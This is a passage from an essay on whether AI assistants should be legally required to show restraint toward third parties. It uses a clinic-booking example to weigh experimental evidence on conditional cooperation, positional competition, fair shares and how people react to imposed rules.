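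Some participants may also have misunderstood the game. The Lausanne researchers had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for a group of humans and once for a group of computers that contributed at random. Gifts to the computers benefited nobody. Yet 69 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally with the computers, compared with 76 per cent with humans, and they gave the computers 89 per cent as much as they gave the humans. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave the computers nothing. The researchers suspect that many people wrongly believed they would earn more by matching the others.

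The 7 per cent figure probably underestimates real conditional cooperation, because it leaves out everyone who treated the computers like people out of habit. The 140 participants who gave the computers nothing are a better guide, since they evidently knew how to earn the most. Of these, 61 (44 per cent) were conditional cooperators with humans and 73 (52 per cent) were free riders with humans too. That is not far from the Zurich result, although people who work out the best strategy may be more calculating than average.

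Economists still disagree about how much confusion contributes to cooperation. Some experimenters have told participants which choice would earn them the most and found no significant change in how much participants gave. But Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, do not think the evidence rules out confusion. At the clinic, a patient who held back because she misunderstood her own interest might accept the mandate at first but come to resent it once she noticed how well hoarders did.

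The share of people who cooperate if others do also depends on the game. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that people are more likely to cooperate conditionally when they have less to gain by defecting and when the other player would lose more from it. They conclude that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait. This is partly encouraging for a one-slot rule, since most patients gain only a slightly better time by hoarding, but each of the other patients also loses almost nothing when one hoards, which makes restraint less likely. A reasonable guess from all this is that between a quarter and a half of people would hold back fully because others did, but the evidence comes from games played with tokens, and patients may behave differently.

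### Six surveys about self-driving cars

The best-known evidence about machines comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of Americans, run between June and November 2015. Participants were paid 25 cents each. Most questions concerned a car that could save several pedestrians only by killing its passenger. Participants rated likelihood and support on scales that ran up to 100.

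| Survey | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Imagining a relative on board, people gave a median likelihood of buying of 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that protected its passengers |
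| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points between types of software, people gave the self-sacrificing type a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it |

Even in the fifth survey's most favourable scenario, where software saved ten lives, average support for enforcement was probably between 33 and 46. Support for government regulation was similarly low in the sixth survey when participants imagined only themselves being sacrificed. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but counterproductive, because people who refuse to buy regulated cars will keep having accidents that self-driving cars could prevent.

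They describe the gap between what people want for others and what they want for themselves as "the classic signature of a social dilemma", in which everyone is tempted to free ride. But someone with the assurance ranking could give the same answers. She is also better off if other people's cars protect pedestrians, and would also refuse to be the only one whose car sacrifices its passenger. To find out whether she was a free rider, the researchers would have had to ask which car she would choose if everyone else's minimised deaths, but their surveys did not vary what other cars would do.

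The sixth survey comes closest to testing this, since a regulation would presumably apply to every self-driving car. But participants could still refuse to buy one and keep driving themselves, in which case they could swerve to save their own lives. The survey therefore compared a regulated car with no self-driving car at all. The assurance argument needs a comparison between a restrained car and a loyal one when all the others are restrained. The scenarios also put participants in the car that kills its passenger, which makes the rule's danger to them vivid and makes it easy to overlook the occasions when another car's restraint would save them.

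For these reasons, the fall from 59 to 21 is weak evidence of which ranking people have. It is better evidence that a mandate can put people off a product altogether. That matters for assistants too, because a patient who dislikes a one-slot assistant can phone the clinic instead. The effect would probably be smaller for appointments than for cars that might kill their owners. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that they measured opinions when the issue was new to the public, and that those opinions might not last.

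The later paper *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that what people wanted the car to do in similar crashes depended heavily on whether they judged them as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Most people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, just as users of assistants are also third parties to other people's assistants. A survey that asks them only about their own assistant will not remind them of this.

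Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tried to make people consider every role at once by using a *veil of ignorance*, Rawls's device of choosing rules for a society without knowing one's own place in it. As *Moral Decision Making* describes the experiment, participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the ten people in danger. They had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law required the car to swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it required the car to stay on course, so saving the larger number was also in their own interest.

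*Moral Decision Making* objects that the instructions told participants to answer from pure self-interest, and that stating exact odds turned a moral decision into a gamble. The exact odds are also unrealistic for assistants, because no thought experiment will make the nurse with changing shifts forget for long that a one-slot rule is harder on her. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* has since proposed the same thought experiment for choosing the principles that AI systems should follow.

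People behind a veil of ignorance would vote for the same law whichever ranking they held, as the hockey players did in their secret ballots. Their votes can therefore show that they would support a mandate, but not whether they would be content to live under it.

### Most people expect too little of others

If most people underestimate one another, many conditional cooperators may be using loyal assistants only because of a mistake.

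Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, looked for such mistakes in a worldwide experiment. They matched each participant with a stranger from the same country and offered each a choice between $100 and $70. If both took the $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. Participants knew only a few of the choices would be carried out, and in eleven of the 125 countries all the choices were hypothetical. Among 50,339 people, 69 per cent chose the $70. The share ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to over 90 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

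The final article in *Science*, *Homo cooperans* (2026), covers 101,123 people. On average, they expected only 47 per cent of others in their country to cooperate, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026). People underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, but participants expected 47.6 per cent to do so.

Such pessimism can change what a participant chooses. Suppose she values the donation at v dollars and thinks the stranger will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 70 + pv dollars to her and taking the larger amount is worth $100, so she cooperates if pv is greater than 30. She therefore has to value the donation at more than about $64 if p = 0.47, but only more than about $43 at the true rate of 0.69. If she values it at $50, she would take the $100 when she believes the lower rate and the $70 if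 she knew the true one.

The same can happen at the clinic. If 70 per cent of patients would hold back as long as half the others did, but each expects only 45 per cent to do so, they will all hoard. A law or a published survey might correct that belief. The researchers tested a mild correction by telling a random group of participants that most people worldwide regard climate change as a serious problem. These participants became more optimistic about others and cooperated more, though SAFE (2026), the Frankfurt research institute where Andre works, describes the increase as modest.

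However, this experiment cannot show how many people would free ride. The donation required both people to cooperate, so a participant who took the $100 got nothing from the stranger's sacrifice. For anyone who valued the donation at more than $30, the game was an assurance game. Anna has a stronger temptation to free ride, because she gets the most convenient appointments by hoarding when everyone else holds back. So probably fewer than 69 per cent of people would hold back in her position.

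The economists had already found the same pessimism in a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, reported in 2024 in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. In that survey, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and people underestimated how many others would. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reproduces the question about others, which asked how many out of 100 other respondents would be willing. People didn't have to pay anything if they said yes, so some of the gap might come from their exaggerating their own generosity. The later experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation, because its participants had some chance of losing $30.

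### Handing the decision to a machine

In nearly all of these experiments, people made the choice themselves. Anna would tell an assistant what she wanted and let it do the booking. Delegating the choice may weaken the scruples that lead people to cooperate if others do.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people tasks in which cheating paid and had them instruct a machine to do the work. People cheated more when they could get the machine to do it without giving precise instructions. Hoarding appointments offers a similar temptation, though it is not dishonest in the same way. A patient who would be ashamed to ask for four slots can ask for the most convenient appointment possible and never learn how her assistant got it. Studies in which people make each choice themselves may therefore overestimate the share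 of conditional cooperators among people who delegate.

Earlier research on delegation has produced conflicting results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating to artificial agents increased prosocial behavior in a game where a group that misses a shared target risks losing the money its members kept. In such a game, even a selfish person may want to contribute if the others nearly reach the target. The article also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber on sharing money through other people, in which participants tended to choose the agents who would give the least away. It also cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of a human.

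Hamman's result is more worrying for voluntary restraint, since people choosing an assistant are also choosing an agent. If they choose the one that concedes least to others, providers will have reason to make their assistants more loyal to users. The collective-risk result suggests that delegation does less harm, or even some good, where each person can see that the outcome depends on everyone, but patients at a large clinic can't easily see this.

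*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports how people acted when they could delegate various decisions to a language model. One of the games was a stag hunt, whose payoffs follow the assurance ranking. The cooperation rate was 81 per cent, and people delegated this decision less often than any other, 24 per cent of the time if the other person would know about it and 28 per cent if not. They delegated more than half the time when deciding whether to trust someone. The researchers think people in the stag hunt did not want to risk the model failing to cooperate. This suggests conditional cooperators might welcome an assistant they knew to be restrained and distrust one whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

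### What people choose in an assistant

Recent experiments on assistants themselves mostly measure what users want when nobody else loses by it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The flattering assistant was the most popular, chosen by 54.6 per cent. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many people evidently like an assistant that is on their side. They might like it less if favouring them made somebody else wait longer, but the experiment did not test this.

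In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants negotiated in groups with an assistant that could advise them, coach them or negotiate for them as a delegate. Asked which they would use again, 107 chose the adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach, even though the group did best overall with delegates. Many of those who preferred the adviser said it worked well, and others mentioned trust and control. One wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own". So people do not always choose the arrangement that is best for the group, and selfishness need not be the reason. A law that made a decision for users might annoy even those who would have decided the same way.

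Neither experiment varies how many other people have restrained assistants, and a study that does may not yet exist. It would not be hard to design, with small changes to the contribution table. Suppose twenty participants compete for appointments, and those with later ones have to stay longer in the laboratory. Each chooses between a loyal assistant, which holds several appointments and releases the spare ones too late for anyone else to use, and a restrained one, which books only one. They choose once without knowing what the others will do, and then once for each possible number of restrained assistants among the other nineteen. As in Zurich, one randomly chosen participant's table counts, and the others' first choices determine which row applies.

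The first and last rows of the table would then separate Sen's three rankings:

| Participant's ranking | Nobody else restrained | Everybody else restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Loyal | Loyal |
| Assurance | Loyal | Restrained |
| Other-regarding | Restrained | Restrained |

The rows in between would show how many others must hold back before each participant does too. The clinic example sets this threshold at one half only for illustration. A second round with simulated patients, who lose nothing by waiting, would show which participants had misunderstood the game. Adding a third option, booking by hand without an assistant, would separate people who object to a restrained assistant from those who would give up assistants altogether, which the car surveys could not do.

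The experiment could also measure strain directly, by asking participants with a restrained assistant how much they would pay to exchange it for a loyal one. With the clinic's numbers, that price would stay the same for someone with the dilemma ranking, but for someone with the assurance ranking it would fall to zero once half the others held back. Several weeks would be a better length for the experiment than an afternoon, since a person who readily accepts a one-slot assistant on the first day may feel differently after missing a third appointment she wanted because of it.

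## Which costs disappear when everyone complies

Anna might mind missing an appointment for three reasons. Ben's loyal assistant may have taken the slot while hers held back, which is a *competitive loss*. She may resent keeping to a rule that Ben ignores, which is *unfairness*. Or she may just have wanted the slot, which is a *sacrifice* that would be just as great if Ben's assistant were as restrained as hers. How much of this strain would disappear if everyone complied depends on what the assistant gives up.

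Two cases with invented figures show how much this can vary. Suppose Anna waits 20 days at the clinic if everyone hoards and 30 if only she holds back. She waits 13 days if everyone holds back and 12 if everyone except her does. Holding back therefore adds 10 days to her wait when everyone else hoards, but only 1 day when everyone else holds back too. The other 9 days are competitive loss. She also waits 7 fewer days when everyone holds back than when everyone hoards.

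In the other case, Anna's assistant manages $1,200 a year of her money and spends 5 per cent of it, or $60, on strangers in another country. She would have spent the $60 on groceries. Other people's assistants did not cause this loss, so she is still $60 short if they give 5 per cent too.

| | Clinic: Anna alone | Clinic: everyone | Giving: Anna alone | Giving: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive loss | 9 days | none | none | none |
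| Unfairness | others hoard | none | others keep their money | none |
| Sacrifice | 1 day | 1 day | $60 | $60 |

The clinic figures assume that spare slots are worth little when appointments are easy to get. If a lone hoarder could get much better times than everyone else, more of the cost would remain.

### Competing for things in short supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional goods* in 1976 but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, at least for some time, without lowering their quality. They are positional because who gets them depends on how people rank in something else, such as wealth or qualifications. A specialist's appointments fit this definition because the clinic can't quickly train another specialist. When everyone hoards appointments, the best times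 go to the people whose assistants book earliest and hold the most slots.

Hirsch thought such competition tends to be wasteful. People spend more and more effort on keeping their place, and their individually sensible decisions add up to a worse result than they could have reached by coordinating. Frank (2024), in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist?*, compares this to a stadium where everyone stands to see better, but nobody gets a better view. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, but if everyone sits down, they all see as well as before and are more comfortable.

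However, limiting how people compete does not create more of what they are competing for. Tyssedal makes this criticism of the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who argued that taking advantages such as extra education away from people at the top makes everyone below them better off in some respect. Suppose ten people compete for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If all ten had the same education, there would still be only three good jobs, and employers would need another way to choose, which might favour the same people.

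A law that stopped assistants from sending hundreds of job applications would have the same limitation. It would save employers a lot of reading, and nobody would lose a job for being the only applicant whose assistant held back. But seven of the ten would still be disappointed. The law would do more good at the clinic, where hoarding leaves appointments empty and restraint lets the specialist see more patients. If the clinic could refill every cancelled slot, a one-slot rule would mostly change who got the convenient times, and the average wait would stay about the same.

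Waste may also shrink without a law. In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein accept that positional goods are scarce but argue that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action. A clinic's fee for late cancellations would be one such mechanism.

### How much of a money cost is relative

Frank (2005), *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses Hirsch's term differently, to mean a good that people value largely by comparison with what others have. He reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000, but that most would choose four weeks of holiday when others have six over two weeks when others have one.

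If people judge their income in this way, giving money away may hurt less when everyone does it. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, Frank and Sunstein (2001) make the same argument about safety at work. A worker who buys extra safety when others don't has less to spend and falls behind them. If a regulation makes every worker buy it, they all have less to spend but nobody falls behind. Frank and Sunstein therefore think that regulators who infer the value of safety from individual choices set it too low. They would raise the value of preventing one death from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million.

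These figures imply a rough estimate of how much of the cost is relative. Suppose a worker acting alone would pay at most $400 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, or $4 million per death prevented. If every worker had to pay, her limit would rise to between $470 and $700. A dollar spent along with everyone else therefore hurts her between 57 and 85 per cent as much as a dollar spent alone. By that estimate, losing $60 when everyone gives would feel to Anna like losing between $34 and $51 alone, though she would still have $60 less to spend on groceries.

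Other economists doubt even this much relief. Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, see no reason to believe that relative position matters much to people's decisions or to the valuation of regulations. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position* says Frank and Sunstein's estimate implies that people would spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop their coworkers from getting the same raise. It argues that while some people might pay to reduce their coworkers' salaries, others would surely pay to increase them. It also cites direct evidence that only a minority behave as Frank and Sunstein assume.

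Goods also do not divide neatly into those people value relative to what others have and those they value in absolute terms. In the survey experiment reported in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) found that people care how even their holidays and insurance compare with other people's, and that they also care about the absolute quality of their cars and housing.

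The clinic case does not depend on this dispute. Anna waits 9 days longer for a doctor, and that extra wait would disappear if everyone complied, even if she never compared herself with anyone. The dispute matters in the giving case because comparison is the only reason losing $60 would hurt less when others lose it too. The size of that effect is so uncertain that basing a mandate on it would be unwise.

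### A fair share when others do nothing

Unfairness needs a separate test, because Anna can resent other people's behaviour even when it doesn't leave her worse off. Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) is the best-known account of what people owe when others do not do their part. Utilitarianism asks people to do as much good as they can, and Murphy argues that its real problem is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply while others do not.

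Murphy's remedy is the *compliance condition*, which Noggle (2009) quotes in *Give Till It Hurts?*. It says that a principle of beneficence should not require more of a person when others fail to comply than it would if everyone complied. As Murphy puts it, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share".

Murphy's principle gives Anna a good complaint in the clinic case. She loses 1 day by following the one-slot rule if everyone else follows it too, but 10 if nobody else does, and by Murphy's standard nobody can demand the extra 9 days of her. Her share of giving, however, is $60 whether or not other people give, so Murphy would still expect her to pay it. His principle therefore doesn't justify refusing to give anything until everyone else does.

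This also depends on how the assistant decides what to give. Suppose 1,000 users could meet a need of $60,000 by giving $60 each, but only 100 of them have an other-regarding assistant. An assistant that always gives 5 per cent still gives $60. One that assigns strangers a high weight w might give as much as $600, because most of the need would otherwise go unmet. It would then be making Anna pay nine other people's shares as well as her own, which is what Murphy objects to. If everyone complied, both assistants would give $60.

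The main criticism of Murphy's limit is that it is too rigid. In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Each could save a child with a small sacrifice, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane need not save the second child. Noggle retells a larger version by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a hundred people are drowning and only one of a hundred bystanders will throw a life-preserver. It seems absurd that she may throw one and stop. The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) argues that those who need help shouldn't suffer for other people's failings either, and that they have much more to lose than the helpers.

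Horton's solution is to treat unfairness as a reason that grows stronger as the extra cost rises. That reason is too weak to excuse Jane, since saving the second child costs her so little, but it could be decisive if the cost were high enough. Anna's complaint about the clinic still stands, because if she alone held back, she would lose 10 days and only slightly shorten a few strangers' waits. But if $600 of her money could save someone's life, Horton's view might require her to give it.

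Some critics who reject Murphy's limit agree that he has identified a real wrong. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) argues that people must do what others leave undone, but that anyone who fails to contribute wrongs both the people they don't help and the people who take over their share. If everyone contributed, no one would have to take over another person's share, so universal compliance removes this unfairness whether or not Murphy's limit is right.

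Universal compliance does not remove unfairness in the rule itself. Murphy thought that a demand that falls on everyone equally could not be unfair in the standard sense. Horton answers with the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work and then insists on a second month. Doing this to every prisoner does not make it fair. Similarly, a mandate that took half of every user's money for strangers could treat all users the same and still take more than their fair share.

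### What other people's assistants give back

Universal adoption would also benefit Anna, because she is a third party to everyone else's assistants and gains whenever one of them holds back. Defenders of a broad mandate could argue that this makes up for the sacrifice.

Such a law would often leave users better off on average. An assistant that gives other people's interests a weight of w, relative to its user's, gives up a dollar of the user's only to save others at least 1/w dollars, which is $2 at w = ½. If those others all use such assistants too, the average user gets back at least $2 for each dollar she gives up at that weight. If only a share s of them do, and the benefits are spread evenly, she gets back at least s/w dollars for each dollar, so she is sure to come out ahead on average if s is greater than w.

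When the recipients are the strangers abroad, s is zero and users get nothing back. If the assistants instead gave money to one another's users at random, the average user would give $60 and receive $60, which would be pointless. Sharing computing time could work better. Suppose Anna's assistant lends other users 20 hours of computing a year at night, when those hours are worth $5 to her in total, and borrows 20 hours when she is busy and they are worth $15. She gives up something each time it lends, but she is $10 better off over the year.

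However, Anna would still get these benefits if she secretly replaced her own assistant with a loyal one, and she would also save the $5. Unless she has Sen's assurance ranking, the benefits do not make her own assistant less of a burden.

A lending scheme could avoid this by lending only to users whose assistants also lend. Anna would then lose $15 of benefits if she dropped out to save $5. The clinic cannot set such a condition, because it cannot shorten its waiting list only for patients who hold back.

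### Who gains least

An average can also hide people who lose. Suppose a mandate covers both bookings and bargaining, and forbids assistants to push the other side to the worst terms it would accept. These invented figures show what three users might give up and get back in a year:

| User | Gives up | Gets back | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who queues, buys and sells about as much as most people | $40 | $100 | +$60 |
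| A landlord with ten applicants for every flat | $300 | $60 | −$240 |
| A retired man with a private doctor, who haggles with tradesmen but sells nothing | $80 | $15 | −$65 |

The landlord loses under the law because she has a strong bargaining position. A loyal assistant could get her tenants to pay as much as they could bear, and few people could ever do the same to her. Other landlords' compliance doesn't help her, because she wasn't losing tenants to them. Her tenants gain what she gives up, and she gets almost nothing in return.

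The retired man loses because other people's assistants rarely affect him. His own assistant affects many tradesmen, but nobody's assistant haggles with him or delays his appointments. A hermit would lose little, since his assistant would seldom have to hold back for anyone. The people who gain least are those whose assistants affect strangers much more often than strangers' assistants affect them.

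Economists find something similar in models of competition for status. *Cardinal Sins?* confirms Frank's view that such competition is a social dilemma, but shows that the arrangement that maximizes total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were under competition. In effect, the rich would pay for the harm they cause to those below them, as a factory might pay for polluting a river.

The landlord might still owe her tenants better treatment, but she would not accept the mandate just because everybody else complied. Rawls's argument for coercion requires the good to be to everyone's advantage, so it would not cover her. The law could compensate her, as Russell suggested for Harriet, though her tenants might object to paying her for not exploiting them.

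### Which constraints the assurance argument can support

The assurance argument works best for limits on how assistants compete for scarce things, especially where the competition destroys some of what people want. Good examples are a one-slot rule and bans on holding several restaurant tables for one dinner or flooding a landlord with applications for flats the user doesn't intend to rent. In each case, users mostly need protection from one another's assistants, and once they have it, they lose little by holding back.

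Universal compliance is a weaker argument for limits on hard bargaining. People who buy about as often as they sell would sometimes gain and sometimes lose from such limits, and would save the time their assistants now spend haggling. People who are always on the stronger side would only lose. The argument therefore supports a rule for private sales of used goods better than one for rents or wages.

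If giving is compulsory, universal compliance can remove only the resentment of people who would happily give $60 if everyone did. There may be many such people, and they matter if the required amounts are small. Everyone else would still want the money back. Defenders of the law would have to argue that the strangers need the money more than the users do, as they would for a tax.

A law requiring assistants to give third parties a general weight w would combine all these constraints. It would stop Anna's assistant from hoarding appointments, which she might welcome once Ben's assistant had stopped too. But the same weight could also lead her assistant to send her grocery money abroad, and Ben's compliance would not replace that money.

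## Whether people cooperate as willingly when the rule is imposed

A one-slot rule would inconvenience Anna very little if every other patient followed it, but she might resent it just because it is the law. The assurance argument assumes that someone who would gladly hold back if others did will be just as glad to do so when she has no choice. Economists and psychologists have often found that pressure weakens people's own reasons for doing something, an effect they call *crowding out*.

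Suppose compulsion makes holding back worth r less to Anna, because it annoys her or because she can no longer feel generous. With the assurance payoffs, restraint is then worth 1 + 3x − r to her, while hoarding is still worth 2 + x. She prefers restraint when

x > (1 + r) / 2

If r is zero, the threshold is one half, as before. If r is 0.4, more than 70 per cent of the others have to comply. If r is 1 or more, she would want a loyal assistant even if all of them did. A law can also make people more willing (*crowding in*), which makes r negative and lowers the threshold. The evidence about r comes from laboratory games and from surveys about the pandemic and the climate, so applying it to assistants involves some guesswork.

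### Weak penalties, chosen and imposed

In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) compared laws that students chose with laws that the experimenters imposed. The 102 students were at the University of St. Gallen and played in groups of three. Each had 20 points and could keep them or put any number into a common project, which paid every member half a point for each point in it. A student who kept all 20 was therefore 10 points better off than if she had contributed them.

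The law required everyone to contribute everything. Anyone who contributed less lost 4 points under a mild law and 14 under a severe one. A selfish student would therefore obey the severe law but break the mild one, because she would still come out 6 points ahead after the penalty.

Forty-two students decided what to contribute with no law and under each of the two imposed laws. The other 60 voted on whether their group should have each law, and said what they would contribute for every possible result of the vote. These were the average contributions, as a share of the full amount:

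| | No law | Mild law | Severe law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters decided | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Students voted | 22% after rejecting the mild law, 15% after rejecting the severe one | 64% | 96% |

Imposing the mild law made no statistically significant difference to how much students contributed, but they contributed about three times as much when they voted for the law as when they rejected it. The published version, Tyran and Feld (2006), *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, reports the same pattern.

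When the penalty was severe, students contributed about as much whether or not they had chosen the law. A mandate that was hard to evade could therefore probably achieve restraint whether or not users had wanted it. But a student who contributes to avoid losing 14 points may still wish she could keep her money, and contributions alone don't show how many students felt that way.

Where the mild law passed, students who had voted against it contributed 68 per cent, slightly more than its supporters, so it did not succeed just because cooperative students had voted for it. The vote changed what students expected of one another. They expected about 25 per cent of the full amount from the other two if neither had voted for the law, and about 95 per cent if both had. Tyran and Feld conclude that people treat a vote for a law as a commitment to obey it, and that conditional cooperators respond by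 obeying it too.

### A fine that creates an assurance game

In St. Gallen, students under an imposed law didn't know whether the others wanted it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment that could separate the effect of choosing a rule from the effect of who had voted for it. At Brown University, 276 students in groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a randomly chosen partner from the group each time. They then voted on a fine of 12 points for anyone who defected while their partner cooperated. A computer randomly either counted a group's votes or ignored them and made the decision itself, and it told the students which had happened. These are one player's points:

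| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50 | 10 |
| **Defect, no fine** | 60 | 40 |
| **Defect, with the fine** | 48 | 40 |

The fine turns the dilemma into an assurance game, as a mandate is supposed to do. But in the formula for Anna's threshold, a is 30 and b is only 2, so a student who cared only about points would need to be about 94 per cent sure that her partner would cooperate before doing so herself.

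Without the fine, 15 to 18 per cent cooperated in the next round. With it, the rates were:

| | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

Even an imposed fine raised cooperation a great deal. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that a fine adopted by vote raised it by 55 percentage points. They attribute about 36 of these points to the fine itself, 14 to the group's having chosen it, and 4 to the larger share of supporters in groups that adopted it. The gap between chosen and imposed fines persisted over the next ten rounds, with students cooperating 65 per cent of the time under a chosen fine and 33 per cent under an imposed one, though some of that difference arose because supporters more often met other supporters.

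Tyran and Feld's explanation implies that people would cooperate just as much under an imposed rule if they knew that others had voted for it. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with another 148 students. They told some that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine, which the computer then imposed regardless of the votes. Among the fine's supporters, 62.5 per cent cooperated, compared with 82 per cent when the votes had decided whether to impose it. They estimate that information about the votes explains only about a fifth of the effect of choosing. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* uses the term "democracy premium" for the effect that remains after allowing for who votes and what their votes signal.

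A later analysis, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result in the 2010 data but found no such effect in a second experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Two experiments are only enough for a guess, but choosing a rule may help mainly where people need to rely on one another. If so, a vote would make patients more willing to follow a one-slot rule but would do little to help Anna accept giving $60 to strangers abroad.

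Patients could vote on a rule for their own clinic, but a uniform mandate would probably come from a legislature. Most users would then feel they had as little say in it as the students had in the computer's decision. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend from small groups to a state or nation. It is safest to assume that a national mandate would raise cooperation, but by less than a rule users had chosen together.

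### Willing if asked, less willing if told

Surveys are more direct evidence of strain because they measure how people feel about a rule rather than whether they obey it. In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, Schmelz (2020) surveyed 4,799 people in Germany during the first lockdown. They rated how far they would agree to take each of five precautions if the government strongly recommended it, and how far they would agree if the government made it compulsory and checked. Economists call people *control-averse* if they agree less when the government enforces the measure.

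Respondents were most put off by compulsion when it applied to an app that would trace their contacts. Thirty-six per cent fully agreed to use the app if it was voluntary, but only 18 per cent did if it was compulsory. Forty per cent agreed less when it was compulsory, and 12 per cent agreed more. Average agreement also fell for compulsory vaccination and compulsory limits on meeting people. For masks and limits on travel, the increases and decreases in agreement cancelled out.

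The tracing app is the most like a restrained assistant of the five, because it is software on a person's own device that works partly for other people's benefit. But it would also have used data about people's movements and contacts, which a one-slot rule doesn't need, so the figures for the app may overstate how much users would mind the rule.

In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) asked 3,306 Germans similar questions about five climate measures, such as giving up short flights or keeping cars out of city centres. On average, people agreed less with the measures if they were enforced, and the drop was about one and a half times as large as for the pandemic measures. For example, 43 per cent fully agreed to heat their living room to no more than 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 15 per cent did if it was compulsory.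 Schmelz and Bowles had expected conditional cooperators to welcome enforcement because it would stop others from taking advantage of them, which is the assurance argument, but the survey did not support this.

People who described themselves as more altruistic agreed more with voluntary measures, but they also reacted more negatively to enforcement. This counts against a mandate on assistants, because altruistic people are the most likely to accept restraint.

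However, the questions didn't say how many other people would comply in either case. Someone who already expected most people to follow a recommendation would gain no reassurance from enforcement. Users of assistants today have good reason to think that most other people's assistants are loyal, so enforcement could reassure them. People can also change their minds about a voluntary measure, so part of the fall in agreement may reflect the value they place on having a way out rather than a loss of goodwill. Still, people's answers about voluntary measures were a fair guide to what they did. Six weeks after the German app appeared, downloads equalled about 37 per cent of suitable phones, almost exactly the share of respondents who had fully agreed to use it.

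Schmelz and Bowles credit mandates with reducing smoking and getting people to wear seat belts, and do not conclude that governments should give up on them. Bowles told Mother Jones (2026) that mandates can sometimes get a society past a tipping point, but with a drawback. Both happen in the clinic example if r is 0.4 and the law raises compliance from nearly zero to 90 per cent. Anna then likes restraint less than she would without compulsion, but still prefers it to hoarding.

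### Trust in government

In Schmelz's survey, people who distrusted the German government were more control-averse about all five measures. This may be because people take enforcement as a sign that the government doesn't trust them, and respond with distrust of their own. People who thought most others could be trusted were also more control-averse, perhaps because they expected their neighbours to cooperate anyway and saw little need for compulsion.

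Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, questioned the same 2,653 people in spring and autumn 2020. Full agreement to compulsory vaccination fell from 44 to 28 per cent, while agreement to voluntary vaccination hardly changed. The fall was larger among people who had lost trust in public institutions, including the government, science and the media. Because the study compares the same people's answers over time, it is better evidence that trust matters than a single survey would be. But average trust stayed high, so a loss of trust cannot explain most of the decline.

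Under a mandate on assistants, users would have to trust the government with software that may read their mail and manage their money. People who distrust the government would probably resent this more than most and be slower to believe official reports that other people's assistants comply. The surveys support the guess about resentment but did not test the one about official reports.

### What people learn from a law

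A law can also make people more willing to cooperate when they learn from it how others are likely to behave. If Anna hears that 70 per cent of voters supported a one-slot rule, she learns that most patients disapprove of hoarding, and she may expect them to hold back. Tyran and Feld's students reasoned this way when they said what they would contribute if the others had voted for the law. The imposed mild law needed no votes, so students could not learn this from it, which may be why it had so little effect.

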